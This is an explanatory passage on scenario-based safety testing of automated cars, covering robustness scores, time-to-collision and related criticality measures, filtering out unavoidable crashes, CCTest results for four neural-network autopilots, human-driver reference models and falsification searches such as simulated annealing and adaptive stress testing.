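
### Scores calculated from a written requirement

The templates require someone to design a score for each type of scenario. Signal temporal logic automates part of that work. It is a notation for requirements about quantities that change over time, and every formula in it has a set method for computing a score, called its robustness. The sign of the robustness shows whether the run met the requirement, and the size shows by how much the run met or missed it.

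Consider this requirement for the closing-car example: "For the first three seconds, always keep a gap of at least the distance covered in one second, and never brake harder than 5 metres per second squared." The second half might be there to protect the traffic behind. As a formula, with speed v in metres per second and T equal to one second, it reads

G<sub>[0,3]</sub> (gap ≥ vT ∧ braking ≤ 5)

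where G means "always", the subscript gives the period in seconds and ∧ means "and".

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out the recipe. Each inequality becomes the amount by which it holds. "And" becomes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "not" reverses the sign. "Always" becomes the smallest value over the period and "eventually" the largest. The sound car from the earlier example, starting 40 metres behind the slower one, produces this trace:

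| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Gap − vT | 5 − braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 28 | 30.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 27.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 24 | 24.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 22 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 20 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The robustness is 0.5, the smallest number in the last two columns. Without the braking rule, it would equal Hauer and colleagues' score for the same run, so their margin is a special case of robustness.

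At longer gaps, the braking rule keeps the robustness from reflecting the gap condition. This car always brakes at 4, so the last column is always 1 and the robustness can't exceed 1. With a starting gap of 100 metres, the gap condition has 60.5 metres to spare, but the robustness is 1, as it is at 80 and 60 metres. The score starts to fall only when the starting gap drops below 40.5 metres, one metre from the performance boundary. An optimiser starting at 100 metres therefore can't tell from small changes in the gap which way to search.

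Rescaling helps a little. If the tester divides the first condition by 30 metres and the second by 5 metres per second squared, the slope begins at 45.5 metres instead of 40.5, but the rest of the range is still flat.

Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and give an example with "or". A car must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). This means that either the engine speed is at most 4,000 rpm or the road speed is above 20 km/h, so the score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm, the score is 1,000 whether the car is going 10 km/h or 60, so it gives the optimiser no information about road speed. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the problem worse, even though the car would behave the same way.

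One response is to replace the minimum and maximum with other operations. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) tests an additive version. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of operations can remove the scale problem, so their method does not combine the two values. Each round, it picks one requirement to try to break, favoring the one whose value has fallen furthest relative to its own past range. An "or" is broken only when both parts fail at the same moment, so the method scores one part only at times when the other is already broken. They tested it on models of an automatic gearbox, a fuel controller and a magnetic levitation device. Multiplying an output by factors from a hundredth to a thousand hardly affected the results. None of these systems drives in traffic, but the problem and the remedy depend only on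 the form of the requirement.

Using the smallest value over time also ignores how long a violation lasts. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 19 driving rules with a score for each, defines the clearance rules by both the largest violation and the sum of all violations. Suppose one car comes 3 metres too close at a single time step and another is half a metre too close for ten steps. The first is worse by the largest violation, 3 against 0.5, but the second is worse by the sum, 5 against 3. Changing the formula can therefore change which test a search returns, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

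Chang and colleagues' rule about staying on the road shows how a sensible score can have a flat region. The natural score is the area of the car that is off the road. For a car covering 9 square metres, that score stays at 9 once the whole car has left the road, whether it is 1 metre away or 50. They add the square of the distance to the road, which makes the scores 10 and 2,509.

### Time-to-collision and its relatives

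Many testers take their score from traffic research, which had ways of measuring near misses long before automated cars. The best known is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and course. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Hayward introduced it in 1972, and according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is still the most used measure of this kind.

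*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews dozens of such measures. Three others are useful for following another car. Time headway is the gap divided by the rear car's own speed, so the one-second rule is a minimum headway of one second. Required deceleration is the braking that would just avoid a collision. If the front car holds its speed, this is u²/2d, where u is the closing speed and d is the gap. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the braking available, and once it reaches 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

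The measures disagree about which situations are dangerous. The first column below is the closing-car example at a gap of 40 metres. In the second, a car is driving 5 metres behind another at the same speed, 108 km/h:

| Measure | 30 m/s behind 20 m/s, gap 40 m | Both at 30 m/s, gap 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 4 s | infinite |
| Time headway | 1.3 s | 0.17 s |
| Required deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 0 |
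| Brake threat number (brakes give 8 m/s²) | 0.16 | 0 |
| RSS margin | −70.4 m | −74.1 m |

The tailgating car scores as perfectly safe on time-to-collision, required deceleration and brake threat number, because all three are calculated as if the front car will hold its speed, in which case the gap never closes. A search that minimises time-to-collision would therefore miss tailgating, one of the most common kinds of dangerous driving. Headway can be used to detect tailgating, but it doesn't depend on the front car's speed, so the first column would still be 1.3 seconds if that car were parked.

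Time-to-collision fails more often at intersections. It is finite only if the model predicts that both vehicles will be in the same place at the same moment. Westhofen and colleagues point out that this is improbable if the model treats each vehicle as a point, so the result is infinite in many scenes even where the paths cross. An optimiser then gets the same score across much of the scenario space. Giving the vehicles their real size, or predicting several possible paths for each, reduces the problem.

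Another option is post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it. It distinguishes a one-second miss from a five-second miss, but it can be calculated only after the event and only if both vehicles pass through. If an emergency braking fault stops a car short of the junction, there is no post-encroachment time to score. For urban intersections, Westhofen and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

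A tester who uses one of these measures as an oracle also has to choose a pass mark, unless the measure is a safe-distance rule, which already includes one. Time-to-collision, for example, is defined without a threshold, so the tester has to decide whether two seconds is acceptable.

### Adding several measures together

The easiest way to combine several measures is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. Unlike the minimum, which hides all but the smallest measure, the sum includes every measure, but the result depends on the weights.

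Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used such a score on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. A simulated pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car, and the optimiser varied the pedestrian's path, the speeds, the weather and the time of day. It tried to minimise

total distance to other road users − length of the journey − 1,000 × number of accidents

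The total distance is a sum over every time step and every other road user. If a pedestrian is on average 20 metres away over 100 time steps, that pedestrian adds 2,000 to the total. Bringing the average down to 10 metres improves the score by as much as an accident does. With 1,000 time steps, reducing the average by one metre has the same effect. The weight of 1,000 was supposed to give priority to accidents, but whether it does depends on how often the simulator records positions.

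Even so, with a limit of 200 simulations, the guided search found twice as many collisions as random testing, so a rough score can be much better than none. Ebadi and colleagues tested no other weights, so the comparison does not show that these were good. It also covers only one crossing scenario.

Averages cause a similar problem. *SafePlanner* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the average distance to the other vehicle, the car's offset from the centre of its lane and its heading error. If the cars are 50 metres apart for 19 seconds of a 20-second run and 1 metre apart for the remaining second, the average distance is 47.6 metres. A run with a steady distance of 30 metres looks more dangerous by average distance, although the cars never get close to each other.

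Other scores count infractions. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) scores each run as a weighted sum of traffic offences, such as running a red light, leaving the lane or driving off the road, and searches for runs with high totals. The weights come from a public competition based on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The method found failures in a driving program that had scored 100 per cent on the original CARLA benchmark.

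Counting offences ignores near misses. A car that stops ten centimetres from a cyclist gets the same score as one that never meets a cyclist. Small offences can also outweigh a serious one. If running a red light has a weight of 10 and leaving the lane a weight of 2, six wobbles over a lane marking score higher than one red light, and the search will produce scenarios with many wobbles.

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha and colleagues, 2021) keeps the scores separate instead of summing them, and compares runs with a "rulebook", a diagram of which rules take priority over others. Chang and colleagues also turn a rulebook into a number. A rule with m less important rules beneath it gets the weight 2<sup>m</sup>, and a run's total is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. In their example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. Breaking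 the top rule always adds more to the total than breaking all the others together, so no collection of minor offences can outrank a collision. But the total, like a count of offences, doesn't change until the car breaks another rule, so a search still needs the separate scores to guide it towards the next violation.

### Rewarding the zone near the edge

All of these scores treat more danger as better, and the most dangerous test is often one in which another driver rams the car. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, set out to change that. In their simulations, a learning program controls one of the other cars on a three-lane motorway and receives a reward for where it drives relative to the automated car. They divide the road ahead of the automated car into three regions, assuming that the other car holds its speed:

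- In the danger region, a collision is unavoidable even if the automated car brakes fully and at once.
- In the boundary region, the automated car can avoid a collision only by braking hard within its response time.
- In the safety region, it has time to brake less hard.

At each time step, the reward is the area of the other car that lies in each region, multiplied by a weight for that region. Yang and colleagues raised the boundary region's weight and lowered the safety region's weight. They gave the danger region a low weight because real drivers rarely cut in that close.

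In the closing-car example, with the paper's values for response time (0.3 seconds), acceleration (2 metres per second squared) and braking (0.2 to 4 metres per second squared), the danger region ends 12.5 metres ahead of the automated car and the boundary region ends at 17.1 metres. The safety region extends to 284 metres, because a car braking at 0.2 metres per second squared hardly slows down. The boundary region, which the other car is meant to enter, is less than 5 metres deep.

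They trained the other car with this reward and, for comparison, with rewards based on time-to-collision and required deceleration, and generated 1,000 scenarios with each. They count a collision as valid if the automated car ran into the other vehicle, and as invalid if the other vehicle ran into it. The last two columns are averages for collisions after a lane change:

| Reward based on | Collisions | Valid | Gap at cut-in | Time from cut-in to collision |
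|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Required deceleration | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| AuthSim regions | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |

The new reward produced about as many collisions as the others, but far fewer in which the other car did the ramming (17, compared with 68 for time-to-collision). This clearly helps a tester who has to sort through the results.

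But "valid" describes which car hit which, and a car can run into another without having any chance to stop. Closing a gap of 7.22 metres in 0.75 seconds takes an average closing speed of 9.6 metres per second. At that speed, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 11.6 metres, even with no reaction time. Averages can mislead, and the other car may have braked after cutting in, but from these figures, many of the valid collisions seem to have begun inside the danger region that the reward was meant to discourage.

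Like time-to-collision, the regions also don't capture the danger of a small gap between cars driving at the same speed. At equal speeds, all three regions together extend less than a metre ahead of the automated car, so a car that cuts in 2 metres ahead earns no reward, however dangerous it would be if it then braked.

Li and colleagues address this difficulty by defining one test as more critical than another if fewer ways of driving would get a car through it safely. In the closing-car example with the one-second rule, a driver has many safe choices at a starting gap of 100 metres but only one at the avoidability limit of 30.25 metres. The best tests on this scale are the hardest ones that a car could still get through safely. A margin can't identify them because it keeps falling smoothly as the starting gap shrinks below 30.25 metres, so the tester has to work out separately whether any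 car could have passed.

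## Leaving out tests that no system could pass

A car is driving through a town at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Suppose the sensors and brakes need half a second to respond, however good the software is, and the car can then brake at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 18.75 metres while they do, so it stops in 26.25 metres. If the pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision.

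For a car that can only brake, the avoidability limit in this scenario is therefore 26.25 metres. The informative tests lie just beyond it. Compare this car with a faulty version whose software adds another 0.3 seconds, so that it needs 30.75 metres to stop:

| Pedestrian appears at | Sound car | Faulty car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | hits at 8.7 m/s | hits at 11.4 m/s |
| 28 m | stops 1.75 m short | hits at 5.7 m/s |
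| 40 m | stops 13.75 m short | stops 9.25 m short |

A search that rewards harder impacts moves away from the useful test at 28 metres towards distances of 7.5 metres or less, where both cars hit the pedestrian at full speed before the brakes act. Random testing has a milder form of the same problem. If the distance is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres, about 31 per cent of the faulty car's tests end in a crash, and 85 per cent of those crashes are unavoidable, as are all of the sound car's crashes.

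Tests in which a collision is unavoidable still have some use, since the faulty car hits the pedestrian harder at 20 metres. A tester can keep them in a separate set and compare impact speeds, but the tests don't belong in a count of passes and failures.

The limit also depends on which manoeuvres are allowed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes about 0.8 seconds, so with the half-second delay the car needs just under 20 metres to swerve past the pedestrian. The test at 20 metres is therefore barely passable if the next lane is empty, but impossible to pass if a lorry is coming the other way.

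Crash-seeking tools produce many crashes that are of little use to a tester. In their review of testing methods, Li and colleagues cite a program that placed other vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed. It generated 1,109 crashes, and the other vehicles were to blame for all of them. Another tool, DriveFuzz, generated 31 crashes, and other vehicles were to blame for 10. But blame is only a rough guide to whether the system under test could have avoided a crash. A car that runs a red light slowly and in full view is at fault, but a competent system should still brake for it.

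### Judging a crash after the run

The simplest remedy is to discard the unavoidable crashes after the search has found them. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, checks the last two seconds before each collision. It counts the crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more than *v*²/2*a* + 1.5 metres of clear space ahead, where *a* is 6.5 metres per second squared.

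At 15 metres per second that distance is 18.8 metres. The rule doesn't allow for reaction time, so it would classify a collision with the pedestrian at 20 metres as avoidable. The two-second window is also a problem because the sound car hits that pedestrian about 1.6 seconds after she steps out. The window therefore begins while the road is still clear, and a clear road satisfies the rule. *Teach-to-Crash* presents the measure as weak evidence and not as a substitute for reachability analysis.

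*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a stricter definition. The method edits an attack into an ordinary scene. The car must drive as it originally did until a set moment, which gives it a reaction delay. The scenario is avoidable if, from then on, some path stays on the road and touches no other road user. Being struck from behind doesn't count as contact.

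The computer searches for this path knowing the attacker's whole future movement, which a real system can't know. Suppose the pedestrian steps out and then either stops or runs on. Swerving in front of her works if she stops, and swerving behind her works if she runs on. A safe path exists in both cases, but a driver who has to choose before she does may pick the wrong one. The method therefore also tries a fixed braking response that uses no knowledge of the future. If that response succeeds, a real system could have survived the scenario.

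### Building the tests from measured abilities

Critical configuration testing (CCTest) calculates the limit before the test is run. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to places where the car under test has to give way, such as a junction with a yield sign. The car can wait, or it can go before the other vehicle arrives. The decision is hardest at the point where going becomes safe.

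The method needs three functions for the car under test:

- B(v), the distance it needs to stop from speed v
- AT(v, x), the time it takes to cover distance x when accelerating from speed v
- AV(v, x), the speed it has reached by then

Some autopilots have explicit formulas for these values. For autopilots that don't, the testers measure the values in the simulator. To find B, they put an obstacle in front of the moving car and increase the distance until the car stops without hitting it. They find the other two by having the car accelerate on an empty road.

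Suppose the car is at distance x from the area where the two routes cross, and that area takes up c metres of its route. Another car is approaching the area from distance a at the speed limit L, and a stationary car blocks the road f metres beyond it. Waiting is safe if B(v) ≤ x. Going is safe if the car can clear the area before the other one arrives and then stop in time:

L · AT(v, x + c) ≤ a and B(AV(v, x + c)) ≤ f

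If the routes merge instead of crossing, the arriving car also needs room to brake, which adds B(L) to the left side of the first condition.

The testers then look for the most critical tests, those that leave the fewest safe ways through. The worst case that the traffic rules allow is an arriving car travelling at the speed limit and a stationary car ahead, so the testers need to vary only the distances. The most critical test in which going is still safe has the smallest a and f that satisfy both conditions.

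InterFuser, one of the autopilots tested, has a top speed of 5 metres per second. When it starts from rest at a crossing 20 metres long, the limit for the arriving car is 24 metres, because InterFuser needs 4.8 seconds to clear the crossing and a car at 5 metres per second covers 24 metres in that time. The limit for the stationary car is 2.3 metres, which is InterFuser's stopping distance from top speed. If the arriving car is closer than 24 metres, InterFuser can still pass the test by staying where it is.

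The drawback of measuring the functions on the system under test is that the results treat a slow reaction as part of what the car can do. In the pedestrian example, the faulty car's measured stopping distance would be 30.75 metres. A tester who used that as the limit would discard the test at 28 metres, the only one of the three that exposes the fault. CCTest can therefore show that a car misjudges what it can do, but not that it brakes late. To catch late braking, the tester has to compare B with what the brakes and tyres can deliver.

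### What the tests found in four AI autopilots

The four autopilots were InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. All are open systems in which neural networks turn sensor data into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Li and colleagues tested them in the CARLA simulator on merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. The car started with just enough room to stop, either at rest or at 4 metres per second (always 4 for lane changes). The arriving car was usually up to 40 metres away and the stationary one up to 520. Because the simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation, they ran every test case five times.

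The same autopilot drove the arriving car, so if that car failed to brake for a vehicle that had merged safely ahead of it, the crash still exposed a fault in the software under test.

InterFuser's results at the yield sign, starting from rest, show the pattern. The counts below leave out the tests in which the stationary car stood right at the exit of the crossing:

| Arriving car's distance | Safe choices | Safe runs out of 70 |
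|---|---|---|
| 0 m | wait | 0 |
| 10 m | wait | 0 |
| 20 m | wait | 2 |
| 24 m | wait or go | 27 |
| 25 m | wait or go | 25 |
| 30 m | wait or go | 70 |

InterFuser pulled out every time. At 10 metres, it was in the crossing at the same time as the other car in all 70 runs, and at shorter distances it often hit the other car. Small errors in the measured functions could explain the failures at 24 metres, but not those at 10 metres, where InterFuser only had to stay still.

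Li and colleagues later sorted the failures by type. Transition failures occur around the point where the right choice changes from waiting to going. "Irrational" failures are those in which a car fails a test after passing a more critical one. The percentages are shares of the test cases:

| | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | transition 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | transition 9.5% | transition 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | transition 2.5%, irrational 4.9% |
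| Lane change | transition 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | never changed lane | never changed lane | never changed lane |
| Yield sign | transition 65.5% | transition 60.3% | transition 71.5% | unsafe almost throughout |
| Traffic lights | transition 6.7% | transition 16.0%, irrational 7.3% | never went | unsafe throughout |

LMDrive often turned right at junctions when its route went straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement. It also couldn't overtake a parked car on an otherwise empty road.

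These percentages depend on how many easy and hard distances the testers included, so they are not crash rates. A grid with more distant cars would lower them. Four conventional autopilots had transition failures in 47.5 to 61.2 per cent of the same kind of test, so the problems at yield signs are not limited to neural networks.

The table's traffic-light entry isn't a driving error. The light turned yellow as the run began and stayed yellow for 3 seconds, then all directions had red for 2 seconds. Transfuser's top speed is 4 metres per second, so in those 5 seconds it can cover at most 20 metres, which is the length of the crossing alone. Li and colleagues explain that it could not go safely and was right to wait, yet the later paper lists its behaviour as an overall failure. A system can be too slow for its job without making a wrong decision, so testers should report slowness and wrong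 decisions separately.

The irrational failures matter more for limit-testing, which assumes that a system that passes at the limit will also pass in easier conditions. When InterFuser merged from rest with the arriving car 25 metres away, it passed all five runs with the stationary car 200 metres ahead. With the stationary car 240 metres ahead, which should be easier, it crashed in one run out of five. That crash could mean that a small risk is present everywhere and happened to show up there, but this would be just as much of a problem, because passing five runs at the limit would then prove little. Either way, some tests have to cover easy cases.

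The traffic-light tests give another reason to do so. InterFuser and MILE seemed to do well in them because they drove on, which was usually safe. But they also drove on when the testers showed them a light that was already red. CCTest had missed this because it tries only cases near the limit.

Ordinary benchmarks can penalize a car for crashes it did not cause. The same four autopilots also drove long routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking that multiplies a car's score by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle, whoever caused it. Background vehicles caused 25 of the autopilots' 104 crashes in ordinary traffic. Transfuser ranked second although it caused the most crashes of the four in that traffic. The benchmark did reveal the tendency to run red lights.

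### Starting inside the safe set

CCTest requires someone to analyse each type of junction by hand. Chou and colleagues get the same assurance from a computed safe set. If the system fails in a run that starts inside the set, a better controller could have stayed safe.

They sampled starting states on the edge of the set, where the fewest safe actions remain, and also in its interior. They then let the car in front brake, speed up or play the moves that a game calculation found most damaging. The requirement was to stay at least 1.7 seconds and 4 metres behind it. These are some results for starts on the edge with the front car braking as hard as the model allows:

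| Cruise controller | Broke the requirement | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, weakest setting | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, strongest setting | 100% | 13% |
| Predictive, looking 0.2 s ahead | 100% | 17% |
| Predictive, looking 2 s ahead | 29% | 13% |

A proportional controller adjusts the car's speed in proportion to the error, while a predictive one plans several steps ahead. Chou and colleagues had not tuned any of these controllers properly, so the table shows that the method can distinguish between designs, but it doesn't show how good commercial cruise control is.

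A tester needs to start runs from both the edge and the interior, because interior starts were sometimes harder. When the front car held its speed, one controller broke the requirement in 42 per cent of runs from the interior and 31 per cent from the edge. The extra room led it to speed up, so it reached the edge later and faster. Edge starts usually produced more failures when the front car was accelerating away, because any danger then came in the first few seconds.

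The set also depends on how hard the model lets the car brake. Chou and colleagues used a comfort limit of about 2.9 metres per second squared, although they give the car's physical limit as about 7.9. From 20 metres per second, the car stops in 68 metres at the comfort limit and in 25 at the physical limit. Their set therefore leaves out many states from which an emergency stop could prevent a collision. Every test inside the set is fair, but the tests don't reach the limit of what the car could avoid.

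Where traffic is too complicated to compute the safe set, *FREA* (2024) trains a neural network to estimate it, and uses the estimate to restrain the vehicles that attack the system under test. *SaFeR* (2026) uses the same idea to filter out impossible scenarios. Both note that if the training runs all come from one driving program, the estimate covers only part of the true safe set. It treats states that this program never escaped as inescapable, even if a better one could have escaped them, so the filter may discard the tests that would expose the program's faults.

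### What a good human driver could avoid

The limits so far are based on what a machine could do, but regulators and courts more often ask what a good human driver could have done. In *(Legal) Human Limited Edge Case*, Feichtinger (2021) proposes setting the limit using physical values that courts and accident investigators already accept, and running track tests at that limit. He reasons that an automated car must first be at least as good as a person.

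UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, includes a model of a "competent and careful" driver. When another car cuts in, the model responds in stages:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The cut-in becomes noticeable | other car 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s |
| Starting to brake | a further 0.75 s |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s, up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

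The model treats the cut-in as dangerous if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 24 metres per second cuts in ahead of an automated car travelling at 30, so the gap closes at 6 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 6.9 metres before the model driver brakes, 3.1 metres while the braking builds up and 0.9 metres after that. The model driver therefore avoids contact if the gap was at least 11 metres when the cut-in became noticeable. A machine with the same brakes that started braking after 0.5 seconds would need only 7.1 metres.

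This is the main reason for calling the human standard too lenient. A cut-in at 9 metres counts as unpreventable for the model driver, so a test plan built on the model would omit it, although a fast-reacting system should pass it. The regulation's original text partly addresses this with a separate requirement. The car must avoid the collision if the time-to-collision exceeds u/12 + 0.35 seconds when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, where u is the closing speed in metres per second. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In this example, the threshold is 0.85 seconds, or 5.1 metres. If the cut-in became noticeable 0.72 seconds earlier, when the gap was 9.4 metres, the formula requires more than the model driver can achieve.

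Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time varies with how quickly the other road user's behaviour departs from what a driver would expect, so it reacts quickly to a sudden swerve and more slowly to a gradual drift. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) simulated NIEON in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent. The researchers worked for Waymo and the set of crashes was small, but the comparison shows that a machine can avoid crashes that a model of an always attentive human cannot.

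Defenders of the human standard can reply that no real person is always attentive, so NIEON is already a higher bar than the average driver, and that a minimum doesn't stop anyone from demanding more. This reply is reasonable for deciding who may sell a car, but weaker for finding faults, because a tester looking for faults wants tests that are beyond the human limit but within the machine's.

The other objection is that these models cover only the response to a hazard, while much of careful driving happens before one appears. A driver who sees a parked van hiding the pavement may slow down in case someone steps out. At 12 metres per second instead of 15, the car in the first example stops in 18 metres, short of the pedestrian at 20 metres. A later addition to Regulation 157 partly addresses this with a second driver model, which can brake gently before a cut-in becomes urgent. The machine-based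 limits have the same gap, because any calculation that starts when the pedestrian appears takes the car's speed at that moment as given.

If the run starts earlier, the test also covers the car's approach speed. But a car travelling at 8 metres per second can stop in little more than 9 metres, so with no limit on how much it may slow down, it could avoid a collision in almost every test. The tester then has to decide how slowly a careful driver would pass a parked van.

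## Searching for cases at the boundary

Once a tester has a useful score and a way to set aside impossible tests, they can search for the worst case or map the whole performance boundary.

A worst-case search suits a team that wants to know whether anything is wrong. A single avoidable failure may be enough to block a release, and engineers can start debugging from it. Mapping the boundary takes more runs, but it helps when everyone accepts that the system has limits and needs to know where they are. In the closing-car example, where the boundary is at 39.5 metres, a worst-case search over gaps from 31 to 100 metres would end at 31, with a margin of −8.5 metres, and might never try 39 or 40. An operator setting a top speed or an engineer comparing two releases needs to know where the boundary is.

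### Searching for a failure

Falsification is the search for a counterexample, a test case in which the system breaks a stated requirement. One common method is simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal:

1. Simulate a starting test case and calculate its score, where lower means more dangerous.
2. Change one or more parameters slightly and simulate the new test case.
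3. If the new score is lower, continue from the new case. If it is higher by an amount Δ, continue from it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
4. Stop at the first failure, or carry on to collect more.

At a temperature of 1, the search accepts a score that is worse by 0.5 about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. If it never accepted worse scores, it would get stuck in the first dip it reached, even if there was a deeper one elsewhere.

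In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used an adaptive form of simulated annealing to test Baidu's Apollo software. The scenario came from a database of 143 crashes between passenger cars in China, in which rear-end crashes were the most common type. The automated car follows another car on a straight, dry road, and the parameters are the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing the parameter ranges into small steps gives 60,480 test cases. Each run is scored by its smallest time-to-collision.

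The search ran 11,000 of these cases. It kept count of which parameter changes had led to dangerous cases and made those changes more often. It also took smaller steps near a crash and, instead of repeating a test case, moved to the nearest one it had not tried. Zhou compared it with a version that lacked this last feature, a genetic algorithm and random testing:

| Method | Runs that ended in a crash | Share of known crash cases found |
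|---|---|---|
| Adaptive annealing | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Same, without the nearest-untried step | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random testing | 4.4% | 25.1% |

Judging by the published figures, the known crash cases in the last column seem to be all the crashes among the 60,480 test cases. There are about 2,600 of these, and the adaptive search missed about 80. Zhou's formula counts only the cases that at least one of the four methods found, but the figures can't have been calculated that way. If they had been, the four methods' shares of the harmless cases would add up to at least 100 per cent, and they add up to only 56. The other methods also seem to have had about 15,000 runs each, not the stated 11,000, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of the adaptive search.

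The 84 per cent "coverage" in the paper's abstract is a different quantity, the share of runs in which the time-to-collision fell to two seconds or less. None of these figures measures accuracy, because the method doesn't predict the results of cases it hasn't run.

They also don't show how many of the crashes were avoidable. In the hardest combination of speeds and braking, the automated car travels at 16.5 metres per second behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.85 metres per second squared. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared would need a gap of 17.3 metres to avoid a crash there, but the test cases include gaps as small as 13.5 metres.

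The genetic algorithm in the table is a form of evolutionary search, which improves a group of test cases at once. Zhou's version starts with 100 cases and scores each one. It then pairs them up, choosing the more dangerous cases more often. Three times out of four, a pair produces two new cases that mix the parameters of both. For example, a new case might combine one parent's high speed with the other's short gap. The algorithm also occasionally changes a parameter at random. The 100 most dangerous cases form the next group, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm found about three times as many of the crash cases as random testing.

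Mixing parent test cases works best when a dangerous feature from one case stays dangerous in combination with features from others. Otherwise, the search can skip mixing and use the simpler "(1+1)" algorithm, which keeps a single test case, makes one altered copy and continues with whichever has the worse outcome for the system under test.

### The likeliest path to a failure

Both of those methods fix the parameters before a run starts. Adaptive stress testing makes choices during the run and looks for the failure that needs the least unusual behaviour from the system's surroundings. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable early use of it on a prototype system for preventing mid-air aircraft collisions.

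At each step, a learning program observes the simulation and picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a move by another vehicle. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, which is close to zero for an ordinary event and very negative for a rare one. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failure. A failure brings no penalty and may earn a bonus. Over many runs, the program learns to pick the disturbances that maximize its total reward.

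Suppose the car ahead can cause a collision either by making one emergency stop, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or by braking moderately three times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 5 each time. The three moderate moves have a combined probability of 1 in 125, so they are eight times as likely as the emergency stop. Adding the natural logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking, with −4.8 for the moderate braking and −6.9 for the emergency stop. A plain worst-case search might well choose the emergency stop, because it does more damage.

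Sitorus and colleagues applied the method to a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The learning program steered two other ships by giving each of them up to five new waypoints, with changes of direction limited to 30 degrees. After 10 million training steps, it caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Across five separate training runs, the number of situations with a collision ranged from 64 to 69. Each run took about five and a half days on average.

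Their reward does not use measured probabilities, however. It favours smooth courses over sharp turns and rewards steering towards an interception. A smooth course is more believable than a zigzag, but the results don't show how likely real ships are to behave this way. The count of 68 also includes any collision with the ship under test, whether or not a better system could have avoided it.

Estimating how often failures happen is a separate task.

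### When a search finds nothing

One failure shows that the system does not meet the requirement, and anyone can run the test again. If a search finds no failures, either the system has none in that space or the search missed them, and a tester can't tell which from the result alone.

The ship experiment includes examples of both. Sitorus and colleagues trained three learning programs on the same task. Two used a standard algorithm called PPO, one of them with a memory of what it had seen earlier in the run, and the third used another standard algorithm, SAC. They describe these traffic situations in detail:

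| Situation | PPO with memory | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | collision | collision | collision |
| 66 | collision | none | collision |
| 96 | collision | collision | none |
| 77 | none | none | collision |
| 44 and 89 | none | none | none |

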